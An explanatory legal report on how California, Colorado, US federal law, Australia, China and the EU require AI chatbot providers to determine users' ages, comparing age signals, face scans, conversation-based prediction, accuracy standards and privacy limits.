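Some app users will have no signal. Operating system companies have until July 2027 to offer the age question on devices set up before 2027, and makers of apps already on those devices have until then to request a signal. A September 2026 amendment, which GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces, also exempts operating systems that anyone may copy, change and redistribute, such as most versions of Linux. The signal describes the device's main user, so it may be wrong for a younger brother who borrows the phone, but the Act does not hold the chatbot company liable for that error.

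### A user who arrives by browser

Suppose a boy of the same age opens the chatbot's website on a laptop and has never installed the app. The company receives no age signal for him, because it only has to request one when someone downloads and launches an app. If he had the app on his phone, the company's knowledge of his age would also apply to its website when he logged in from that phone, and arguably when he logged in from the laptop.

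Lawmakers considered closing this gap with an earlier version of the amendment, which would have required all browsers and websites to request and collect users' ages, according to EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026). EFF called the requirement a threat to speech, privacy and security. The final version doesn't include it, and EFF dropped its opposition in a July letter headed *A.B. 1856* (2026).

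The company therefore has to apply the test from SB 976 to the boy. That law allows personalised feeds for users whom a platform has "reasonably determined" not to be minors. The company might offer a selfie check with a buffer, and he gets the protections for children if he fails it. If he refuses the check, the company has not determined that he is an adult and cannot safely treat him as one.

Under the fallback in section 21811, the company must rely on "the age determination" made under SB 976, but a chatbot company with no social media feed has never had to make one. Eichen and Leong take the section to mean that the company should apply the same standard itself, which is the only reading that makes the fallback very useful. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) points out that SB 976 lets a company use age check data to comply with other laws, whereas the draft rules let it use the data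 only to comply with SB 976. A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot might therefore have to check the same person twice.

### A typed-in birth date that counts as knowledge

Under California's draft rules for SB 976, a chatbot company could not rely on a birth date that a user types in at sign-up. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the rules rejects self-declaration because minors can easily claim to be adults and few meaningful checks stop them.

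If the girl sets up her own phone and types the same false date there, the phone reports that she is 18 or over, and the chatbot company is then deemed to know that she is an adult. Under section 560 of the draft rules, an adult signal can likewise count as actual knowledge for a social media platform, which need not make any further determination. An unchecked birth date therefore has a legal effect when entered in the phone's settings that it lacks when entered on a website.

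The Act does not require anyone to confirm the birth date. *FAQ Digital Age Assurance Act California Youth Safety on the Internet* (2025) stresses that the account holder only has to "indicate" an age, and contrasts this with Utah, where app stores must verify the ages they collect.

There is a reasonable case for the difference. The Act expects an adult or the user's parent to enter the birth date. A father setting up his daughter's phone has little reason to lie, and he doesn't yet know which apps she will want. For a young child, his entry may be more accurate than any face scan, since it can distinguish a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. The Act also forbids the companies it covers from prompting users to change their age.

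The case is much weaker for older teenagers, who often set up their own phones. Nothing checks that the account holder is an adult, so a 16-year-old can register as 18 with one false entry, and every app on the phone will receive the same wrong age information. Nobody can yet say how often this will happen, because the system starts in January 2027.

The main safeguard is the exception for clear and convincing information. The Act's examples are ages that an account holder has given to the company, such as when a parent creates a child's profile. They don't include what a user tells a chatbot. A single message saying "I'm 13" would probably not be enough, but months of messages about ninth-grade homework might be. OpenAI's age prediction could therefore override an adult signal, though presumably only when the evidence was strong. A 55% estimate that a user is a minor would hardly be clear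 and convincing.

This gives providers an incentive not to look for evidence of a user's age. A company may not willfully disregard evidence it holds, but the Act does not require it to search conversations for such evidence. A provider that never looks will rarely have evidence that contradicts the signal, and if it makes a good-faith effort to comply, the Act protects it from liability when the signal is wrong.

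### What the SB 976 draft rules accept

Estimation matters most for users without a signal. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) lists the methods that the draft accepts. One is "biological or behavioral signals", which seems to cover both face scans and models that estimate age from how someone uses a service. Others are verified information other than age, cryptographic proof, government identification, and any method that satisfies the international standard.

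California's draft requires any method a company chooses to be reasonably effective at identifying under-18s, give consistent results, and have measurable accuracy, but it sets no minimum accuracy. A model that misses 12% of minors, the leaked rate for ChatGPT, would fail New York's limits but might pass in California if the Attorney General considered 12% reasonable.

The draft sets firmer rules for particular weaknesses. A company using face scans must guard against photographs, recorded video and digitally altered faces. If a method's error rates are known to differ between demographic groups, the company must take reasonable measures to reduce the differences. This would apply to several of the face-scanning algorithms that NIST tested, because they pass girls as adults more often than boys. A company may not make government identification its only method, and it must let users appeal.

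A company's conclusion about a user's age must also be reasonable given everything it knows about the user, including data it uses for marketing. EPIC's *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026) proposes going further and requiring companies to use information they already hold before asking for more. That would favour prediction from accounts and conversations over selfies. It would protect privacy by reducing what users hand over, but it would also give an advantage to companies that have already collected a lot of data. FPF's *California SB 976 Comment Letter* (2026) takes no position on which method is best, but says a stated age has some use as one layer among several.

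When an age check is inconclusive, New York sometimes lets a platform presume that the user is an adult. California's draft rules do not accept an inconclusive result as a reasonable determination, and the state's Department of Justice explains that it wanted to distinguish its rules from other states' on this point.

The draft would also require a platform to post a report on its website with a figure for how well its method identifies minors and a description of how often it tests the method. If that duty reached chatbot providers who use the SB 976 test, the public would no longer depend on leaks for OpenAI's error rate. The duty may not reach them, because Adam's Law itself requires only a "high-level description" of how a provider determines ages.

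These rules are not yet final. The Department proposed them on May 15, 2026, and was still reviewing comments in late November, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). SB 976 requires it to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. The state's Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review them, so a full review that began in early December would end in the second half of January. Substantial changes would require another 15 days for comments. The "reasonably determined" test applies from January 1 even if the rules are unfinished, so providers may have to start with only the draft as a guide.

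### Colorado requires an estimate

Colorado's chatbot law, House Bill 26-1263, requires operators to "estimate" users' ages by "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 29, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers publicly available AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation. This definition is broader than California's, which requires that the system be able to sustain a relationship. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, wants the state to exclude general productivity tools and coding assistants.

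Once an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, offer privacy tools, and try to prevent sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. Parents campaigning for stricter rules told Colorado Newsline that phrases such as "reasonable measures" give companies too much discretion (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*).

Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft that the Attorney General's office filed on August 11, sets out the details of the age check. Much of it resembles California's. A method must be reasonably effective at identifying under-18s and give consistent results. Identification cannot be the only option, and an inconclusive result cannot be used to show that someone is an adult.

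The draft also requires error rates to be in line with the industry standard. The state wouldn't have to choose a number, and the requirement would tighten as the industry's methods improved. But a company could comply with a poor method if its competitors' methods were equally poor. It also isn't clear what the standard would be for account-based prediction, since companies publish almost no error rates for it.

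Colorado gives a typed birth date less weight than California does. Operators must use age signals from devices and app stores, but they may not willfully disregard reliable evidence that contradicts a signal. "Reliable" is an easier standard for that evidence to meet than California's "clear and convincing". Operators also may not rely solely on self-declaration, so an operator that used only a phone's signal would be taking a risk if that signal was just a birth date someone had typed in.

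Colorado's draft differs most from California's approach in how it treats conversations. It requires operators to reassess a user's age as new information arrives, including context from conversations, behaviour and payment methods. When the Department decides whether an operator ignored clear evidence that a user was a minor, it will consider whether the user directly stated their age, repeatedly talked about grade-level or high-school situations, or consistently appeared as the child in stories about parents. A provider that doesn't look for such clues may break the rules under Colorado's draft, while California lets providers choose whether to look.

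In Common Sense Media's test accounts, users talked about middle school and then wrote that they were 13, which fits this list closely. Under the Colorado draft, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend leaving those accounts in the adult version.

Colorado therefore clearly accepts age prediction like OpenAI's as a continuing check, but is less certain to accept it as the only check. The draft's list of generally accepted methods includes matching an ID to a live photo, cryptographic proof, an assessment based on a verified email address, and anything that satisfies the international standard. Neither face scans nor behavioural models are listed separately, although both could qualify through the standard, or as commercially reasonable methods given the operator's size and resources.

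| | California, user with an age signal | California, user without one (draft) | Colorado (August draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed-in birth date | Enough, if entered at device setup | Not enough | Not enough alone |
| Face scan | Not needed | Accepted if reasonably effective | Probably accepted |
| Evidence from conversations | Overrides the signal if clear and convincing | Must be weighed if known | Must be used to reassess age |
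| Accuracy | No test | No fixed rate | In line with industry rates |
| Inconclusive check | Not applicable | User not shown to be an adult | User not shown to be an adult |

Colorado's rules may still change. The Department issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, where EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Department kept the January 1 date in its revised draft. It has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and the Chamber objects that this promise is not binding.

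### Federal law and the bills in Congress

The main federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), sets rules for companies that collect personal data from children under 13, according to the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). A company needs a parent's consent if its service is aimed at young children or if it actually knows that a user is under 13. COPPA doesn't require a general assistant to find out whether a user is under 13, and it doesn't cover teenagers.

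COPPA may even have discouraged age checks. A selfie is personal information, and a company that asks everyone for one will collect some from 11-year-olds before it knows it needs their parents' consent. In a February 2026 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, said it would not act against general-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine age, if they keep it secure, delete it promptly, tell users about it, and choose methods likely to be reasonably accurate. The statement sets no maximum error rate. It makes estimation less risky under federal privacy law but does not make an estimate sufficient under any state's law.

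Two bills would add federal rules for chatbots, but neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. The GUARD Act, as introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would require chatbot providers to verify every user's age and would bar minors from AI companions. A typed-in birth date would not count. A provider could ask for government identification or use another commercially reasonable method that reliably shows whether someone is an adult. A face scan with a large buffer might qualify, but a model that missed 12% of minors probably would not. The KIDS Act, a package of child safety measures in the House of Representatives, has milder chatbot provisions, mainly about what chatbots must disclose to minors.

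### Free speech

The First Amendment protects adults' right to speak and receive lawful speech, including anonymously, and gives minors a narrower version of that right. NetChoice and EFF argue that age checks burden this right because adults must hand over data or accept a restricted service before they can read or say anything. Supporters of the laws reply that shops have long asked for proof of age, that modern checks can reveal very little about a person, and that a rule about an AI assistant's flattery or memory limits the product's design, not the ideas anyone may discuss.

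In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from minors and that adults have no right to access it without proving their age. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

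The ruling helps justify laws that require age checks for a chatbot's erotic roleplay, which resembles the material in the Texas case. It does much less to justify age checks before ordinary conversation, because adults have a right to discuss politics or illness with an assistant, and most of that speech is lawful for minors too.

California's design code, a 2022 law on children's privacy, is a closer parallel because it offers much the same choice as Adam's Law. Businesses must either estimate the age of child users with a reasonable level of certainty or extend children's privacy protections to everyone. NetChoice sued, and a district court blocked the code. In March 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the age estimation requirement but kept other provisions blocked as too vague. NetChoice had challenged the age estimation requirement as a whole, and the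 court found that it had not shown how the requirement would affect the full range of businesses covered. The court did not decide that the requirement was constitutional, so a company could still challenge it as applied to its own service.

The same court ruled in September 2025 that NetChoice's challenge to the age checks in SB 976 was premature because the checks would not begin until 2027. That reason will no longer apply in January 2027. A successful challenge would also cast doubt on Adam's Law, which uses the SB 976 test for users without a signal.

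Courts would have to weigh each method's burden against its benefit, and the two tend to rise together. An age signal requires almost nothing of adults, but opponents can argue that it does little to protect minors who lie about their age. Face scans and ID checks stop more minors but burden adults more. A state that accepts several methods is in a stronger legal position than one that requires identification, because fewer adults lose access altogether.

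## What do Australia and China require of companion chatbots?

Australia requires an age check when a chatbot is likely to produce certain harmful material for children, and many providers can avoid the check by blocking that material. China bars minors from virtual partners and relatives, and requires providers to recognise minors and switch them to a restricted mode. Neither country requires every user to prove their age.

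### Which chatbots Australia's codes cover

Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes. Trade associations drafted them, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered the last six on September 9, 2025. eSafety had objected to an earlier draft because it did not cover companion chatbots inside social media and messaging services. The chatbot rules have applied since March 9, 2026.

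Australia's rules cover dangerous content rather than relationships. eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), which contains the terms common to all the codes, defines five restricted categories: pornography, other high-impact sexual material, material that encourages or explains suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, realistic images of shocking violence, and encouragement or instructions to kill or seriously injure someone. Text counts as material, so the codes can cover erotic roleplay and a private conversation about suicide, neither of which triggers an age check under the UK's Online Safety Act.

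The codes cover different chatbots depending on where people use them. eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025) covers any standalone service that lets users generate material with machine learning and could produce restricted material, unless its controls make that risk "immaterial". A general assistant can therefore fall under the code even if it does not imitate a friend. Inside a social network, messaging app or online game, the chatbot rules cover only features designed to simulate a friendship or an intimate relationship, so they do not cover an ordinary assistant built into a social network, although the same assistant might be covered as a separate app. eSafety's *Schedule 4* (2025) still requires the network to consider the assistant when rating the risk of its other features.

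eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025) treats a risk as "immaterial" if its consequences are insignificant or its likelihood is very low. eSafety considers the consequences of this kind of material almost always significant, so the risk is generally immaterial only if its likelihood is very low. It adds that even general-purpose services that clearly prohibit such material usually carry some risk, because people find ways around the safeguards. A ban in the terms of service is not enough, and eSafety expects filters on the training data, the users' prompts and the chatbot's replies.

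This makes it hard to say whether ChatGPT is covered. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay on accounts registered to teenagers in Common Sense Media's tests. But the definition depends on what anyone, including adults, can generate with the service, and a provider would need similar evidence about suicide and violence content.

### How a risk rating triggers a check

The provider of a covered chatbot rates it separately for each of the five categories of material, based on how likely Australian children are to use it to generate that material.

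| Risk that children generate the material | Rating | Age check |
|---|---|---|
| High, or generating it is the service's main purpose | Tier 1 | Required |
| Moderate | Tier 2 | Required unless the provider prevents the output |
| Low | Tier 3 | Not required |

The provider makes this assessment itself. It must consider, among other things, whether it permits the material, how old its users are and how many children use the service each month, and it must record its method and reasons. Under the common terms, providers had until September 2026, six months after the codes took effect, to complete a first assessment. Schedule 6 does not require a first compliance report before March 2027, so there is little public evidence yet of how strictly providers rate themselves.

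An "AI girlfriend" app that sells sexually explicit chat is automatically in Tier 1 for sexual material, and it must check ages before giving users access to the app or to that material. If the same app rates its risk for suicide and self-harm as moderate, then for that category it may either check ages or instead prevent harmful replies, test its model regularly and correct the weaknesses it finds.

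A provider can therefore avoid age checks by blocking the material, even if its filters sometimes fail. If they almost never fail, the service falls outside the chatbot rules. If the risk is moderate, the provider may strengthen its filters instead of checking ages. The code describes this option as systems that "prevent" the output, but the duty must allow for some failures, because a service that prevented the output completely would have an immaterial risk and would not be in Tier 2. Schedule 6 supports this reading, since it accepts that some providers do not fully control the model they use and must rely on other measures.

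A Tier 1 provider has no such choice. It could presumably block the material, rate itself again and move to a lower tier, but that would remove most of what an explicit chat service sells.

Blocking restricted material instead of checking ages means nobody has to hand over a selfie or a document, but adults lose access to the material too. The chatbot rules also leave a gap for children. A 13-year-old can have an affectionate virtual boyfriend without any age check, as long as the filters stop explicit sex and the other restricted material. New York's law covers flattery and emotional dependence, but the restricted categories do not include them.

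When an age check is necessary, eSafety accepts that a provider may apply it only to the risky parts of a service, if the provider can reasonably keep children out of those parts. A 15-year-old could then still use an assistant for chemistry homework, but not its explicit mode.

### Which checks count as appropriate

The common terms list methods that eSafety will consider appropriate, including photo ID matching, facial age estimation, credit card checks, digital identity wallets, a parent's statement of the user's age, and an age signal from another company that has carried out an appropriate check. The list also includes using AI to "estimate age based on relevant data inputs", which describes OpenAI's age prediction well. Ofcom's list for the UK does not include this method. A user's own statement of age is not enough on its own, and neither is a contract term that forbids children to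 join.

Even if a method is on the list, providers must take into account the same four criteria that Ofcom uses. Like the UK, Australia sets no minimum accuracy. eSafety leaves each provider to decide what error rate is acceptable, given its risks and its users. A model that missed 12% of minors, the leaked figure for ChatGPT, would not fail automatically in Australia, though it almost certainly would in New York. The provider would have to show that 12% was reasonable, which would be difficult for a service offering explicit chat to a large teenage audience.

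Account-based prediction has the same timing problem as in New York, because a Tier 1 provider must have its age check in place before the user can reach the service or generate the material. The method suits existing customers better. eSafety says it may be reasonable not to check someone again if the provider can lawfully use data it already holds, such as how long the person has had an account, to infer with reasonable confidence that they are over 18.

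Age estimates also need a buffer, and eSafety wants providers to consider both the method's accuracy and the risk of blocking adults when they set it. In its guidance, eSafety confusingly tells higher-risk search engines that infer age to use "reduced buffer thresholds", although a smaller buffer lets more minors through. It may mean a smaller tolerance for error.

Unlike New York, Australia sets no fixed rate at which age checks must stop attempts to cheat. Providers should take reasonable steps against tricks such as fake documents, deepfakes and virtual private networks, but under the common terms a check can still be appropriate even if some people get around it. eSafety also expects providers to test accuracy across groups within Australia, including Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, because face scans were less accurate for them in the government's technology trial.

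An adult who fails a check should be able to ask for a review. The guidance calls for human oversight of these reviews and a reasonable alternative for people who do not want to show a government ID. The codes do not forbid a provider from making ID its only method, but eSafety considers that such a system would probably be unfair.

If a provider breaks a code, eSafety can direct it to comply, and can seek a fine in court only if the provider ignores the direction. The maximum for a company is 150,000 penalty units. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* gives the current value of that amount as A$54.6 million, for the separate under-16 ban.

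### Several checks in sequence under the under-16 ban

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to enforce it. eSafety closely aligned its guidance on the chatbot codes with its earlier guidance on the ban, so the ban shows how the regulator thinks about age estimation and inference.

Platforms do not have to check every Australian's age. Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages* reports that they need "a sufficient level of confidence" about a user's age, and that there is no legally enforceable accuracy standard. Under the ban, platforms may offer government ID as an option but may never require it, which is a firmer position than the codes take.

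The guidance favours a "waterfall", its term for the successive validation described in the international standard. Buddle Findlay's *Australia's social media minimum age regulatory guidance published* explains that a company starts with the least intrusive method that works and moves to a more intrusive one if the result is uncertain. A platform might first check how long an account has existed, then ask for a selfie, and ask for a document only if the selfie is inconclusive. In eSafety's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry*, the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that platforms can use such layers, together with accessible reviews, to manage errors in inference or estimation.

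That is true of only some errors. As with OpenAI's appeals, a minor whom the first method passes as old enough never reaches the stronger check, so protection depends mainly on how strict the first method is. For users already on the platform, later signs of age can give the company another chance to catch the mistake.

A social network that includes a high-risk companion chatbot must apply both regimes, which set age limits of 16 for an account and 18 for the companion's explicit features. Suppose a face scan estimates that a new 19-year-old user is 21. She gets an account, because 21 clears the limit of 16 even with a four-year buffer. But if the platform uses the common threshold of 25 for the limit of 18, she needs another check before she can use the explicit features. The codes require companies in this position to consider how to meet both duties while collecting as little personal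 information as possible, so the platform should reuse what it has already learned about her.

In its *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance update* (March 2026), eSafety gave priority to enforcement against platforms that show "systemic failure" to keep under-16s out. The regulator takes a similar approach to the chatbot codes, generally acting on systemic failures rather than isolated incidents. A provider is unlikely to face enforcement because a single child gets through, but it might if its method regularly lets children through.

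### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, consulted on a draft of its measures from December 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). It issued the final text with four other government departments on April 10, and the measures took effect on July 15, 2026. They are binding, although their title includes the word "interim".

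Article 2 of China's interim measures on anthropomorphic interactive AI services, translated in full by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), covers services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools unless they involve such interaction. A general assistant is therefore outside the measures while it helps with spreadsheets, but its provider might come under them if it became a regular source of comfort. The measures do not specify how much emotional conversation is enough.

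Article 14 of China's rules forbids providers to offer minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships, even if the conversations are clean. Australia's chatbot rules would allow a 13-year-old to have an affectionate virtual boyfriend, but in China providers may not offer one to anyone under 18. Minors in China may use other human-like services, but those under 14 need consent from a parent or guardian.

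Providers must also have a minor mode, with regular reminders that the chatbot is not a real person and limits on time spent. Guardians can receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. The settings should suit children of different ages. Before these measures, the legal scholar Liu (刘, 2025) wrote in *从限制到调控* ("From restriction to regulation") that China's existing minor modes for other online services depend on identifying the user, limiting what the service permits and giving parents control. Liu argued that a lack of usable information makes all three hard to put into practice, and proposed using AI's greater ability to process information to tailor protection to each child, starting with how services identify minors.

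### How a provider recognises a minor and how a user appeals

Article 12 of the measures requires providers to have users register and give their age and the contact details of a guardian or emergency contact. Article 14 also requires providers to take "effective measures" to recognise minors while protecting their privacy and personal information. Once a provider recognises a user as a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other measures under national rules.

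Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* describes this requirement as mandatory age verification. That overstates the rules, which do not mention documents for this purpose, list accepted methods or set an error rate. A stated age alone is probably not enough, because Article 14 would add little if the registration form were sufficient. The rules seem to allow providers to infer age from a user's conversations.

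Providers must also recognise when a user shows extreme emotions, is at risk of suicide or seems to be growing dependent on the service. A company that already analyses conversations for these signs could look for signs of age with little extra work, so inference is a natural choice. Inference helps satisfy the privacy condition because it avoids collecting an identity document, but it intrudes on privacy by examining some of the most intimate conversations people have online.

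China requires providers to give users placed in minor mode a channel to object. Under Article 21, complaints channels must be easy to use and have a clear procedure and a time limit for replies, and providers must tell users the outcome. City-Yuwa's translation contains no fixed number of days, no list of evidence an adult may submit and no right to a human reviewer. An adult will probably have to show an identity document, since the objection would otherwise rest on the same conversations that led to the mistake. Australia's guidance is more detailed on this point, but China's channel is a legal duty.

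Chinese regulators receive more information about a service before problems occur. A provider must carry out a safety assessment before launching a human-like service and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and it must send the report to the provincial internet regulator. The assessment must cover users' ages and protections for minors. App stores must check that providers have completed it.

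China's fines are small by comparison. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to 200,000 yuan (roughly US$30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order the provider to stop the service, which is a far greater threat to a large company.

### May a provider infer age, or must it ask for proof?

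Both countries let providers infer age from how someone uses a service. Australia lists this as an appropriate method, while China requires effective measures without specifying any. They differ in what the evidence has to show.

In Australia, a Tier 1 provider must assess whether a user is at least 18 before opening the restricted features, so age inference must produce enough evidence that the user is an adult. The codes are unclear about what happens when the evidence is insufficient, because they define access controls as measures that stop users "identified as a child". But under eSafety's guidance, providers should be sufficiently confident that a user is at least 18, so a careful provider would ask for a selfie or another check. In China, a provider must switch modes when it recognises a minor, so a user who has said they are an adult can stay in the ordinary version until something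 suggests otherwise.

Suppose a 16-year-old opens a new account, gives her age as 25 and writes nothing that reveals her real age. An Australian service in Tier 1 cannot rely on her stated age and has no account history to draw on, so it must ask her for other evidence of her age before it allows explicit chat. A Chinese service may reasonably decide not to switch her to minor mode.

The answer is different if the Chinese service offers a virtual boyfriend, because the ban on such relationships for minors has no exception for a provider that did not know the user's age. A provider that relied on inference could argue that its measures were effective, but it would bear the risk of being wrong. Asking for proof of age is therefore safer for providers of virtual partners, even though China's measures do not require it.

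## Does European Union law accept estimation?

European Union law accepts age estimation in some cases, but not in those where it works best. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an online platform may estimate users' ages if its minimum age is below 18 or the risk to minors is medium, but it should verify them if the minimum age is 18. Most AI assistants are not online platforms, so data protection law is the main constraint on their age checks today. A bill the Commission proposed in September 2026 would add duties for chatbots.

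### When the Commission expects verification

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The article does not mention age verification, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) supply the details. The Commission has committed to using them when it judges platforms under Article 28, though following them does not guarantee compliance.

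The Commission sorts age checks into self-declaration, estimation and verification. Its "estimation" covers any method that shows only that a user is likely to be a certain age, so it includes inference and OpenAI's age prediction. Verification relies on physical identifiers or verified sources of identification.

| Situation on the platform | Appropriate method |
|---|---|
| Pornography, gambling, or sales of alcohol, tobacco or drugs | Verification |
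| EU or national law sets a minimum age | Verification |
| The terms set a limit of 18 because of risks to minors | Verification |
| Other risks that less intrusive measures cannot reduce as well | Verification |
| The terms set a limit below 18 because of risks to minors | Estimation |
| Medium risks that less restrictive measures cannot reduce | Estimation |

Self-declaration is missing from the table because the Commission considers it too inaccurate and too easy to get around.

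A platform that estimates ages must use a system that an independent company supplies or independent auditors examine. It should check age before granting access if a later check would not work. It should also offer more than one method, let users contest a wrong result, and publish performance figures such as false positive and false negative rates.

Where the Commission expects verification, estimation can still supplement or temporarily replace it. A pornography site, for example, may use estimation instead if no effective verification method is available yet and the site can prove that its estimates are comparable. This exception should end no later than the first review of the guidelines, although the Commission may adjust the date to the rollout of its age verification app. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that it expected an evaluation of the guidelines in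 2026, so the exception may not last much longer.

The Commission sets a strict standard for age estimation even when the age limit is below 18. Its guidelines describe a fictional social network, SadMedia, that admits users from 13 and enforces the limit with its own estimation model, which has a margin of error of two years either way. The Commission calls this poor practice because many younger children get in and many eligible teenagers do not. Even the best algorithm in NIST's tests had an average error of about two years for ages 13 to 16. If its errors follow a bell curve, about a third of 12-year-olds would pass a threshold of 13, and about a third of 14-year-olds would fail it.

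The guidelines therefore restrict estimation at a limit of 18, where it works best, and accept it at a limit of 13, where it works worst. At 18, a buffer above the limit can stop nearly all minors, and most of the adults it turns away have documents. The guidelines probably accept estimation at 13 because few 13-year-olds have an identity document, so a platform that had to verify them would exclude most of them. A platform with a limit of 13 that relies on face scans will need a second method for everyone near the limit, often confirmation by a parent.

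### Which chatbots count as platforms or search engines

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. Private conversations with an assistant are not disseminated to the public, so ordinary chat in ChatGPT or Claude is not a platform under this definition. Character.AI almost certainly is one, because its users publish their characters. A general assistant that lets users publish their own versions of it is harder to classify, because the Act exempts a public feature that is only a minor, ancillary part of another service and cannot be used without it.

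A social network's duties cover a chatbot inside it. The Commission expects the network to assess the chatbot's risks to minors before offering it, and not to switch it on automatically, list it among suggested contacts or encourage minors to use it. Minors should see a warning throughout the conversation that they are not talking to a person and that the answers may be wrong.

Article 28 exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. A small developer of a companion app may therefore be exempt even if its users publish characters.

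A larger platform cannot avoid these rules by banning minors in its terms. The Commission treats a platform as accessible to minors unless effective measures keep them out. If the terms set a minimum age of 18 because of risks to minors, the Commission expects age verification. The guidelines let a platform restrict only its risky parts, so the Commission would probably expect Character.AI to verify users' ages before letting them into open-ended chat, which the company closes to minors, rather than start with inference as it does now.

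Assistants that search the web may count as search engines under the DSA, which defines these as services that let people search, in principle, all websites and that return results in any format. That could include a written answer. An assistant that answers only from what its model has learned does not fit the definition. Article 28 does not apply to search engines. However, search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission designates as very large must assess and reduce their risks to minors, and the Act lists age verification as one possible measure. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, so this part of the Act is the most likely to apply to it. Because age verification is only one option, OpenAI would have more freedom to choose a method than the table above allows.

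### The AI Act's ban on exploiting age

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to chatbots whether or not they are platforms. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation and materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

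The ban does not require anyone to check ages. It covers systems that have this effect, whether or not they were designed to, so a provider might break it without knowing that a particular user was a child. A provider would be in a better position if it could show that it identified most minors and changed the chatbot's behaviour for them, and estimation could help it do so.

However, the ban has a high threshold. A chatbot that pressures a lonely 12-year-old into spending her savings might meet it, but one that flatters her probably would not. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not design the AI Act with human-chatbot relationships in mind.

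### Necessity and proportionality

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any chatbot provider that offers its service to people in the EU. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in its *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) that under the GDPR a provider must show that an age check is necessary and proportionate to the risks, and must choose the least intrusive option that works. In many cases the provider must first formally assess the effects on people's data.

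In the EDPB's example of an age check that fails, a provider checks every user's age before showing any content, although all of it is suitable for everyone and free of risk. General assistants carry some risk, so the example does not rule out age checks for them. But it suggests that a provider should check ages before allowing erotic roleplay rather than before answering a question about chemistry homework.

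The EDPB says any age check that the law requires must be effective, since a check that fails to separate minors from adults intrudes on everyone's privacy for little benefit. It sets no maximum error rate but expects accuracy to be adequate and consistent. Commenting on the Commission's draft guidelines, the EDPB (2025) called estimation less precise than verification and repeated its "serious doubts" about self-declaration where the risks are high.

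Prediction from conversations is the hardest method to assess. Most users don't have to provide anything extra, because the method relies on data that the provider already holds. But the provider has to analyse every adult's account to find the minors, and people tell chatbots about their health, sexuality and religion, which the GDPR gives special protection. The EDPB says that age checks should not give providers additional means to profile or track people. The Commission warns that less accurate methods may process more personal data than accurate ones. Its guidelines also forbid platforms from storing the data used for an age check or using it for anything else, which is hard to reconcile with a chat history that the provider keeps anyway.

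Age prediction is easiest to defend when the provider uses only the data it needs and the result only moves suspected minors to safer settings. It is much harder to justify as the sole check for an adults-only feature, and UK regulators hold a similar view. Users also need a way to correct mistakes, especially when software alone makes the decision.

Courts can apply these privacy limits to legislators as well as companies. Inside Privacy reported that in August 2026 the French Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s, partly because the law lacked privacy safeguards for the age checks it would have required.

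### When a face scan uses biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. It prohibits processing such data to identify someone unless an exception, such as explicit consent, applies. A photograph does not count as biometric data merely because it shows a face.

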